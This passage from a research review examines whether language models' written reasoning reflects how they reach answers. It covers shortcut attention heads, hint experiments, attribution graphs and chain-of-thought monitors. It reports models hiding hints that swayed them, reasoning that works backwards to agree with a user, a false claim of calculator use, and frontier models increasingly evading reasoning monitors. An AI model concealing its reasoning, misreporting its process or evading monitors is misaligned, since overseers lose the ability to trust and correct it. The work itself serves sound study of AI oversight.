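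The best evidence on much larger models comes from *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues altered long reasoning texts that models had written for AIME 2025 problems, then forced an immediate answer. Shuffling the lines lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 0.4 points and did not lower that of OLMo-3.1-32B or DeepSeek-V3.1-671B. This resembles Liu's result, but another test shows a difference. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%, still far above the 4.0% it scored with no reasoning. So the model could usually reconstruct the answer from the rest of the text, although this may sometimes have required only one addition, as in a line that reads "21 + 49 =" followed by a mask.

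GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy did not change when the false answer "Thus answer: 123" was added up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, so the model does not simply pick the most frequent candidate. The result is weaker evidence against copying the last stated answer, because the test varied how often the false answer appeared, not whether it came last.

Liu predicted that models would tolerate shuffling less when the reasoning did not end in a number they could copy. On a logical deduction task with three lettered options, shuffling the steps reduced Qwen's accuracy from 89.5% to 39.5% and Llama's from 43.1% to 9.2%. On a task of tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen fell from 88.7% to 58.5% and Llama from 71.9% to 35.9%. By comparison, the small models kept 68% to 87% of the benefit of reasoning when Liu rearranged steps in GSM8K solutions.

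The results match the prediction, but the second task's result has a simpler explanation. The order of the swaps determines who ends up with which object, so shuffled reasoning can describe a different outcome. In the logical deduction task, Llama scored far below the 33.3% expected from guessing, which suggests it may often have failed to name an option. Liu acknowledges that these tasks differ from arithmetic in several ways and does not claim to have isolated the cause.

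Liu's and Garcia's papers are both single-author preprints. Both report that small models tend to follow a stated answer over correct steps, which makes that result more credible. However, no independent study has confirmed Liu's findings about heads.

### A shortcut past the steps, but not past the text

If a researcher changes 1164 to 1174 but leaves 1228 in the last line, a model that copies will still answer 1228. So will a model that adds 264 and 964 again from the question. The edit makes both models look independent of the written reasoning, although the copying model depends entirely on the text.

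Copying the last number also affects claims about which part of the reasoning matters. In Garcia's tests, corrupting the last third of a GSM8K solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the other thirds did not lower it. When the final answer statement was removed, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only four points. The first test had mostly shown where the answer was stated, not where the most important calculation was.

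The steps may still have contributed to the answer before the reading stage began, when the model used 1164 to work out 1228. Once the model has written 1228, it no longer needs 1164, so skipping the steps at the reading stage doesn't show that they were useless.

For most GSM8K problems, the small models seem to need written reasoning. Without it, Qwen answered only 10.6% of the problems it had solved with it. Garcia also interrupted Qwen2.5-3B after each step of its reasoning and asked for the answer. The model was right on 1.5% of problems before any reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. Forced answers understate what a model could do with more room to write, but such a gradual rise would be surprising if the model had usually computed the answer before it started writing.

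*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from a study of multi-step arithmetic. However, it is hard to tell from a model's internal states when it computes a value. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors could identify an intermediate value 64% of the time before the model wrote any reasoning, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. The classifier might have read a value the model had already computed or inferred it from the numbers in the problem, and the study's tests could not determine which.

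In large reasoning models, the copied number may stop changing well before the reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* finds that the model often moves from changing guesses to a stable answer in a single step. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. The steps before that point may have produced the answer even if the model copies its final answer from a much later line.

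Copying can also hide an earlier shortcut. While writing the last line, the model might ignore 1164, work out 1228 from the numbers in the question, and then copy 1228 as its final answer. The heads at the answer position would be copying heads, and any shortcut heads would have acted just before 1228 first appeared, so a search confined to the answer position would miss them. For models that copy, researchers need to run the crossed tests where the result first appears, changing the question and the earlier steps separately to see which one determines the number the model writes.

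## Answers driven by hints and cues in the prompt

When a model gets a numerical answer such as 1228 directly from the question instead of from its written working, both routes use the same numbers, which makes them hard to tell apart. Hints make this easier because researchers know exactly what information they added, where it is in the prompt and which answer it favours. For example, they can add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a question, then change only the letter and look for heads whose output changes with it.

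### Heads that fix on an actor's name

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) gives the clearest account of which heads follow a cue, although the model it studies writes no reasoning. The researchers trained GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a misleading pattern in about 0.3% of the training reviews. One actor's name (the "Good" actor) appeared only in positive reviews, and another's (the "Bad" actor) only in negative ones. They chose both names arbitrarily. They then put the names into new reviews and measured the model's accuracy.

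| Review | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A name that conflicted with the review lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model got every conflicting review wrong.

To find the heads responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching on 200 positive reviews containing the Bad actor, replacing the name in the second run with a random one of the same gender and token length. Most of the direct effect on the label came from L11H2, a head in the last layer, with smaller effects from L10H10 and L10H6. They call these three heads Label Heads. L11H2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed the prediction more strongly towards a label when it attended to that name.

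No MLP had a significant direct effect, but MLPs, especially the one in the first layer, had an indirect effect through the Label Heads. Probably, MLPs at the name's position add what the model has learned about the actor, and the Label Heads then copy this to the position where the model chooses a label.

The researchers checked this pathway by giving the model a random name and restoring only the pathway's activations from the run with the Bad actor. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with the random name, 63.5% with the Bad actor and 72.1% with the restored pathway. The pathway therefore accounts for a little over half of the name's effect on positive reviews and about two thirds of its effect on negative reviews.

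Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model makes a decision before it has processed the whole review, where "before" refers to the order of the words, not the order of the layers. The vector at the name's position cannot contain anything from later words, so a label that a head can read there does not reflect the rest of the review. But the head that delivers the label is in the last layer, and the model combines its output with information from the full text. Even with the Bad actor, the model labelled more than half of the positive reviews correctly.

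They turned this finding into a method for detecting shortcuts, Head-based Token Attribution. It selects heads whose output at the last position pushes strongly towards either label, splits their direct logit attribution by source position, as described earlier, and adds up the contributions for each token. On the rating "4/10", the method gives "10" a higher score than "4", because the rating is clear only once both numbers have appeared. It needs a single forward pass, whereas LIME, an established method that alters the input and measures how the prediction changes, needed 3,000. The two methods were about equally good at ranking planted names above random ones, but the new method left a wider gap between the scores of the two groups.

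The score can mislead if a model has processed a sentence correctly and stored its conclusion at the full stop. The score would then attribute the conclusion to the full stop instead of the words before it, as happened with the comma in the addition example.

Switching off the selected heads reduced the average effect of a conflicting name from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. The Bad actor's effect on positive reviews fell from about 20 points to 1, but the Good actor's effect on negative reviews was still 11 points, down from 41. Some of the Good actor's influence may pass through other heads, or later components may compensate for the heads that were switched off.

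Label Heads meet two of the three conditions for a shortcut head, since they affect the answer and depend on the cue. The third condition, independence from the reasoning text, does not apply to a model that writes no reasoning. A follow-up study could have a model discuss the review before answering, then check whether such heads still push towards the actor's label.

### A model trained to hide its use of hints

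In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to exploit hints in multiple-choice prompts while writing plausible reasoning that never mentions them. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without.

Singhal and Kumar used cross-layer transcoders to look for what retraining had changed inside the model. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs using a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Their transcoders were trained on the original Gemma. Where these failed to reproduce the retrained model's activations, the retraining had presumably added new computation.

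The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features, one in layer 12 and one in layer 15, were active on every prompt tested and never active in the original model. Singhal and Kumar consider them candidate parts of a circuit that hides the hint. However, a feature that is simply active on every prompt does not indicate which answer the hint names.

The pattern of failures was also nearly the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. Training that merely changed the model's writing style could produce the same result, so the correlation does not prove, as Singhal and Kumar say it does, that the model conceals hints by a mechanism that does not depend on their content. They acknowledge that the transcoders could not distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in format, and that the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change.

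The study identifies no attention heads. Transcoders are poorly suited to finding such heads because they approximate MLPs, and only attention heads can move the hint's letter to another position. The 98% accuracy also doesn't show that the model bypasses its chain of thought, since the model may write false reasoning in favour of the hinted option and then take its answer from that reasoning.

### Tracing one answer at a time

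Transcoders are also the basis of attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). An attribution graph is a map of how a model gets from one particular prompt to its next token. To build one, researchers:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with transcoders.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active at each position.
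3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the scores of possible next tokens.

Each contribution is a product:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × its linear effect on the later one

The graph traces only part of the computation, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis. They test it by suppressing or changing features in the real model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

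Their best-known example is 36 + 59. One group of features estimates the size of the sum, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Haiku gave that explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have caused it.

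Three other cases concern reasoning that Haiku wrote before its answer. In one, it needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed features that calculate it, consistent with the written reasoning. In another, it needed the cosine of a large number and claimed to have used a calculator. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news account of the research, the graph showed that the model had guessed.

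In the third case, the user asked the same question and suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5 in the next step. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's suggestion. Anthropic describes the result as an argument designed to agree with the user instead of following logical steps.

In this case, the hint may have influenced the answer through the written reasoning. Haiku used the hint to choose the false intermediate result, 0.8, and then correctly calculated that 5 × 0.8 is 4. If someone had changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have answered 3. In that case, the hint would have influenced the 0.8 directly but the answer only through the text, so a search for shortcut heads at the answer position would miss its influence.

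These cases show that an ordinary commercial model can work backwards from a hint without being trained to do so. They all come from one model, and they don't show how often it does this.

### What attribution graphs leave out

The original graphs treat the attention weights from the run as fixed. A link from the user's 4 to the model's 0.8 means that heads carried information between those positions. But the graph adds up the contributions of all the heads along the link and does not show why any of them attended to the 4. This is a serious gap in a search for shortcut heads, because a head may attend to a hint whatever the reasoning contains, or only because the reasoning directed it there.

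Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have added an explanation of attention to the graphs. If the vectors at the reading position and the source are each approximately a sum of features, the head's matching score is approximately a sum over pairs:

s(i, j) ≈ Σ f(i) · g(j) · m(f, g), summed over pairs of features

Here f(i) is the activation of a feature at the reading position, g(j) is the activation of a feature at the source, and m(f, g) is how strongly this head matches the two features. For example, a head might attend to a hint because a feature for "an answer comes next" matches one for "suggested answer". *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) also looks for the signals that make a head attend to a particular token, and describes them as low-dimensional features that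 the model writes to and reads from tokens.

Either method could help test a candidate shortcut head. If the features that make it attend to the hint stay the same when the reasoning changes, its attention probably doesn't depend on the reasoning. The head is probably using the reasoning if one of those features represents the last written result.

### A detector built from attribution graphs

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use attribution graphs to judge whole reasoning texts. Tracing every token of a long text takes a lot of computation, so their detector, CIE-Scorer, selects a few tokens in each sentence, giving priority to those where the model's prediction was uncertain and a replacement would change what follows. It builds an attribution graph around these tokens and compresses it into one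 vector per sentence.

A second vector for each sentence is the average of the model's hidden states in layer 15. The detector then links the sentences into two graphs, one for each kind of vector, and calculates the distance between the graphs. Training on labelled examples makes this distance small for faithful texts and large for unfaithful ones.

Shen and colleagues tested it on reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares its results with the best from any other method. The F1 score penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

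| Question set | Accuracy, best other | Accuracy, CIE-Scorer | F1, best other | F1, CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 57.5% | 69.0% | 59.4 | 60.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.0% | 78.0% | 67.3 | 71.5 |
| AQuA | 73.7% | 77.0% | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| HLE (biology) | 70.2% | 78.0% | 76.2 | 79.7 |

The study has some inconsistencies. The text reports a 5.4-point gain in accuracy on AQuA, but the results show a gain of 3.3, and a second table swaps the AQuA and HLE scores. On TruthfulQA, the simple baselines' accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 90, but the reported 78.0% does not, so the study may not have tested all the methods on the same examples.

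A bigger problem is that CIE-Scorer learns to reproduce the labels of human annotators, who judged each text by set criteria, such as whether the reasoning looked like a justification for an answer already chosen. No experiment had shown that the answers they marked as unfaithful bypassed the written reasoning. The detector also transfers poorly to and from mathematics. When its training or test set was AQuA, its F1 was usually less than half that of a detector trained on the test set's own domain.

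CIE-Scorer is therefore better suited to flagging suspicious texts than to finding shortcut heads. Its graphs describe MLP features at positions within the reasoning, and it does not examine which heads the model uses when answering.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many claims that models hide their real reasoning come from hint-mention tests, which examine only the text. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, and Anthropic applied it to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news account of the Anthropic study, researchers asked each question with and without a hint to a wrong answer. The six types of hint included a professor's opinion, a symbol marking the desired answers in worked examples, and a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model gave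 the hinted answer, a second model judged whether the reasoning referred to the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava found even less disclosure in three small models. Their hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares that marked the answers. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time, and almost never mentioned metadata or black squares. However, the automatic judge they used to detect mentions was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two other faithfulness tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

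When a hint changes a model's answer but never appears in the chain of thought, it may have bypassed that reasoning, or it may have influenced what the model wrote, with the answer then following from the text. While reasoning, a model repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, which option to consider next and whether to question a step, and a hint can make each choice slightly more favourable to one answer. Mentioning the hint is of little use, since writing it down doesn't help with a calculation the way writing down an intermediate result does.

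Small nudges can add up, even if no single sentence would look suspicious. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of choosing option B, and a hint makes each of 20 sentences raise the odds of B by a tenth. The odds grow by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and the chance of B rises to 43%.

Researchers can test this by copying the start of the hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint and letting the model continue. If the model now chooses B more often than it does without the copied text, the text itself is steering it toward B. With a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the hinted answer generally became more likely as researchers copied more sentences, even though the texts never mentioned the hint. The nudging explanation predicts this gradual increase.

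### How much of a hint's effect comes through the text

Zaman and Srivastava applied the mediation analysis described earlier to reasoning that didn't mention the hint, comparing the hint's direct effect on the answer with its indirect effect through the reasoning text. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4B on two of the sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two.

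The direct effect was generally larger when the metadata gave the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked it, possibly because a model can copy an answer from metadata immediately but has to infer what the squares mean. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the text the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

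The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 0.05 with neither the hint nor the hinted text, 0.25 with the hint alone, 0.45 with the hinted text alone, and 0.90 with both. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.40, but the total is 0.85. Neither measure includes the remaining 0.25 because it appears only when the hint and the hinted text occur together.

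An indirect effect also does not show how the text influences the answer. If the hinted text ends with "so the answer is B", a model that copies the last stated answer will choose B whatever the earlier sentences contain. Zaman and Srivastava take the indirect effect as evidence that the reasoning is not purely after-the-fact justification. The effect is good evidence that the text affects the answer, but the model could still have chosen B first and then written an argument for it.

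They also argue that much of the missing disclosure is incompleteness, because a short text cannot include everything that influenced the model. They sampled 128 texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its texts would reach 0.89 with 16 attempts, so a score near 0.9 does not show that a model usually mentions the hint. For the metadata and black squares hints, extra samples barely raised this chance for the small models.

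Written reasoning can also omit other influences on the answer. In a case study, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* found that the reasoning did not always mention internal features that mattered to the answer.

Attention heads seem to carry information about a hint into reasoning that does not mention it. Zaman and Srivastava converted the output of each attention layer into scores for words, using reasoning texts that contained neither "Stanford" nor "professor". Such words still ranked among the top five at some positions, often near "answer", after transitions such as "however" and at the start of numbered steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, the scores peaked between layers 20 and 25. The information about the hint may affect the next words at these positions, or the model may store it for later. The analysis combines all the heads in a layer, so it does not identify which ones are involved.

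### A patching test for hints

A hint can affect the answer by steering the reasoning text or by bypassing it. Researchers can distinguish the two by repeating the earlier crossed test, replacing the two questions with a hint to A and a hint to B. In a further run, they block the answer position from attending to the hint. The table shows the expected results if the hint has only one route to the answer.

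| Route of the hint | Change the hint, keep the text | Change the text, keep the hint | Block the hint at the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads read it at the answer position | Answer changes | Answer stays | Hint loses its effect |
| Reasoning positions store it | Answer changes | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| It steers the written words | Answer stays | Answer changes | Answer stays |

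The decisive test for a shortcut head is to patch its output at the answer position between two runs with the same chain of thought but different hints. If the head's output from the run with hint B moves the answer towards B, the head carries information about the hint that the chain of thought does not contain. If no head or group of heads has this effect, but patching from a run with hint A and the chain of thought written under hint B moves the answer, the hint influenced the answer through the chain of thought.

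Even then, a shortcut may have operated earlier. Some head must have carried the hint to the positions where the model generated its words. To find it, researchers can give the model the same unfinished reasoning under both hints, locate the points where its next-word probabilities differ most, and patch heads there. The point where Haiku wrote 0.8 would be a good place to look, because that number alone determined the answer.

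Gradual nudging would be much harder to trace. In the invented example of 20 sentences, removing the hint's effect from one sentence lowers the chance of B only from 43% to about 40%. Patching a head at that sentence could therefore seem unimportant even if the same head caused all 20 nudges. Researchers would have to patch the head throughout the reasoning, have the model generate many new samples, and compare how often it ends at B with and without the patch.

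## What a shortcut pathway implies for trusting stated reasoning

Evidence of a direct route from prompt to answer does not by itself justify distrusting written reasoning in general, though people often treat it as if it does. Distrust is justified only if the model used the route for the answer in question, the route carried something that the text omits or contradicts, and the difference matters for how the reader wants to use the text.

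### From a route to distrust

Every prompt leaves a direct route open from the question to the answer, so the existence of one is almost useless for judging whether to trust the stated reasoning. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer few of the GSM8K problems it had solved with it, so for most of them the heads that read the question probably had no finished answer to send along that route.

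A shortcut pathway can also be active and lead to the same answer as the written reasoning. If some heads copy 1228 from the last line of the working while others help compute 1228 from the question, the answer has two sources, and the working is still a valid calculation that a reader can check. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on experiments with edited reasoning, describes a related case in which one internal process produces both the text and the answer. The text can then accurately describe that process even though the answer doesn't depend on the text.

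A model's stated reasoning may agree with its answer on one input but not on the next. The GPT-2 model that Eshuijs and colleagues trained labelled most ordinary film reviews correctly, and its reliance on actors' names became obvious only when a name conflicted with the review. That model wrote no reasoning, but a similar shortcut in a reasoning model could go unnoticed because the written reasoning usually points to the same answer.

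The answer may improve when the direct route overrides the text. In Kang and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes ignored faulty working and gave the right sum. This helps someone who only needs the sum, but the working no longer shows where it came from. An overseer should worry most when the override comes from information that should not decide the answer, such as an answer key left in a question's metadata. In the small models that Zaman and Srivastava tested, that hint generally had a larger effect directly than through the text.

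An equally worrying case involves no shortcut at the answer position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, imagine a model adding up the sides of a triangle with a prompt that contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model may copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning that line. Because the answer depends on the written reasoning, a search for shortcut heads at the answer position would find nothing, yet the reader cannot tell where the 32 came from.

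### Explanations and warning signs

How much an omission from a model's stated reasoning matters depends on why someone is reading it. A doctor reading a model's reasoning about a scan wants an explanation of one diagnosis, while a security team overseeing thousands of automated coding sessions wants warning signs to help it choose which sessions to examine.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

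- Each step is causally relevant, so replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer depends on the reasoning.
- The text discloses every critical cause of the answer.
- The steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

They call the last condition "not a strict requirement" but then count it among four that are jointly necessary. The first condition is also demanding. If a model can recompute 1228 from the question, changing a step in the working may not change the answer, so the step fails the test even when the text leaves out nothing important.

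Stated reasoning can provide useful warning signs even when it leaves out some of the model's computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI tracks monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can detect relevant behaviour from the text, instead of faithfulness. In the paper's example, a model omits 2 × 2 = 4 from a long multiplication, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning.

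A monitor can miss many cases and still be useful. Suppose 1% of sessions involve misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 60% of those and 1% of harmless sessions. A flagged session then has a 38% chance of involving misbehaviour, so suspicious text is strong evidence of a problem. An unflagged session still has a 0.4% chance, down from 1%, so innocent-looking text is only modestly reassuring.

A monitor can miss violations if it gives innocent-looking text too much weight. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed the violation in 19% of the records when it saw only the actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI published neither the number of records nor a reason for the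 difference. The monitor may have accepted the reasoning as an explanation of the actions. AISI also warns that models from the same family can share blind spots.

This result goes against the general pattern. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

### Two readings of the evidence on faithfulness

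Barez and colleagues argue that researchers already treat reasoning text as an explanation without checking it. They collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and had GPT-4o classify each one from excerpts. By this count, 217 papers built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. The proportion was higher among papers on medicine (14 of 35) and autonomous robots (14 of 37). For law and finance it was 3 of 13, too few papers to compare.

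They attribute the problem partly to the transformer architecture. A transformer computes many things in parallel, while a text is a single sequence and can describe at most one of several pathways to an answer. They cite the map of Llama-2 7B by Dutta and colleagues as direct evidence, but this overstates the study, which did not intervene on the pathways it traced.

Barez and colleagues want people to keep reading a model's stated reasoning. They describe reasoning that omits a shortcut as "lossy, not false" and consider it useful once researchers have validated it, but they call reasoning that rationalises a biased answer actively misleading. They answer the objection that people rationalise too by arguing that investigators can check human decisions against documents, and that a higher standard is achievable for models because researchers can inspect their activations.

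According to the essay on overstated unfaithfulness, most faithfulness experiments check whether a model's answer depends only on its reasoning text. Nobody knows the full process behind a model's answer, so a failed test shows only that something besides the text contributed.

Its main analogy is a person asked to name the language most people speak in Paris. A machine takes over their voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets them choose the final word. An honest person says "French", and the experimenter records the answer as unfaithful.

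The analogy works well for edited arithmetic, where GPT-OSS-20B openly corrected most of the planted errors. It works less well for the hint experiments, where nobody inserts text into the model's reasoning and the model still leaves out something that changed its answer. The essay's author regards such omissions as normal, since people also leave out much of what influences them. That is reasonable for the many small factors behind a judgement, but less so when a single line in the prompt decided the answer.

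The author also makes a comparison with self-repair, in which later components compensate for an intervention on an internal feature. Interpretability researchers treat self-repair as a complication and keep studying the feature. The author thinks they should likewise keep studying reasoning text despite its complications.

### Tasks that need written steps

Both sides accept that the written reasoning matters more when a task is hard. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues applied this to oversight in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). As Barez and colleagues summarise the argument, a model needs intermediate steps to solve a hard enough task, so the text is part of the computation. If harmful behaviour takes non-trivial planning, a monitor should be able to read some of that planning.

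A head in layer 20 of a transformer can read what the first 19 layers wrote at earlier positions, but not what layer 25 wrote there. Unless the model generates new tokens, any path from the question to the answer passes through each layer at most once, however many positions it visits. A 32-layer model therefore cannot perform 100 dependent steps that need one layer each unless it writes down intermediate results as tokens and reads them back in at the first layer. With a vocabulary of 200,000, each token carries less than 18 bits of information.

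The essay makes the same point and adds that models need special training to benefit from writing rows of dots. That second claim now looks doubtful, since *Reading Between the Dots* found benefits from filler tokens across several models. But a fixed row of dots carries no results from one step to the next, so it allows more parallel work but not a longer chain of steps.

Tests of a frontier model are consistent with the depth argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when a task requires reasoning, Astra does not seem able to hide that reasoning. Not finding this ability in tests does not prove that Astra lacks it. The depth argument does not prove it either, because it implies that intermediate results must pass through the tokens, but not that a reader will understand them.

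The argument also applies only to tasks that a model cannot do in a single pass, and the number of such tasks is shrinking. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, including tasks where it must answer immediately with a number. OpenAI cites AISI evaluations suggesting that the length of tasks Astra can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

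Changes in architecture can have the same effect. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, in which vectors pass through the same block of layers several times before the model writes a token. If a 32-layer model ran eight of its layers four times each, a path could pass through 56 layers without any extra text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues responded that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

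The harmful part of a task may need little written reasoning, even when the whole task needs pages. A model may need many written steps to design a large program, but almost none to let a slight preference tip one of its design choices, as with hints that nudge the reasoning. The necessity argument is therefore strongest for harm that itself requires planning.

### What developers report

Concern about losing this protection predates Astra. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious interactions for blocking or review. They called the method promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile, so developers should consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was a co-author.

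In March 2026, OpenAI still had reassuring evidence from its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which introduced a test of whether models can follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Low scores suggest that a model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning. By September, Astra was following such instructions in 60.9% of reasoning texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking had managed only 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

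OpenAI measures monitorability by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first one did. The score, called g-mean², is essentially the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less. The gap narrowed among longer texts but remained in two kinds of test. In one, Health Queries: Patient Opinion, a change in the test conditions shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a seemingly independent rationale. However, Astra cited that influence in its final answers more often than Sol did, so it sometimes disclosed there what its reasoning left out. It is unclear from the scores whether the influence reached the answer directly or by changing the reasoning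 text.

Falling monitor scores can also be artefacts of how problems are selected. Guan and colleagues re-examined an apparent decline during the training of a frontier model. Their method samples each problem 30 times with a hint and 30 times without, and keeps those where the hinted behaviour was more common with the hint. If a hint has no effect, about half the problems still qualify by chance, and the monitor loses points for missing an influence that was never there. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to select problems and the rest to score them. With this correction, too few problems remained late in training to report a score.

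OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It treats alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer, and it calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the reasoning. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it gives no figure for that limit.

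The trend seems to have continued. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better performance without written reasoning to base models that predict text more accurately and to some architectural changes, and links models' greater control over their reasoning to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

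Both measures are imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that in some trials the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. It also describes a possible remedy from earlier OpenAI research, which is to use a smaller model that reasons at length. Such a model is easier to monitor and can sometimes match the performance of a larger one that writes little, but it uses more computing power.

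OpenAI no longer relies on text alone to monitor its models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the first layer of its monitoring system is a set of activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use.

### Auditing answers through their heads

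A head-based audit would be narrower than these probes and would only flag answers that depend little on their written reasoning. Existing attempts are far from a working audit for a frontier model. Head-based Token Attribution has worked only in a model that wrote no reasoning, CIE-Scorer does not examine heads, and the CoT Mediation Index can be low even for a model that relies on its written reasoning.

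An audit could take little compute. Once a model has processed the prompt and the reasoning, software can reuse the stored keys and values and recompute only the answer position with parts of the text blocked. Each check takes about as much compute as generating one token. Also blocking the reasoning positions from attending to the question requires recomputing the whole reasoning text. Identifying and validating particular heads would take far more work, and researchers would have to repeat it for each new model and probably each kind of task.

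False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Datta and colleagues found that models often keep the answer they would have given before any reasoning, so an audit could flag many harmless answers. Suppose that half of all harmless answers depend little on the written reasoning, that 10 answers in 10,000 follow a hint they should not, and that the audit catches nine of those 10. It would flag 5,004 answers, 4,995 of them harmless. An audit for heads that attend to one suspicious part of the prompt would produce fewer false alarms, but someone would have to know which part to suspect.

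The audit would also pass some answers that deserve attention. In the triangle example, the answer depends on the text, but the 32 in the text came from the prompt. A model that copies the last number would also pass, even if it ignored every earlier step.

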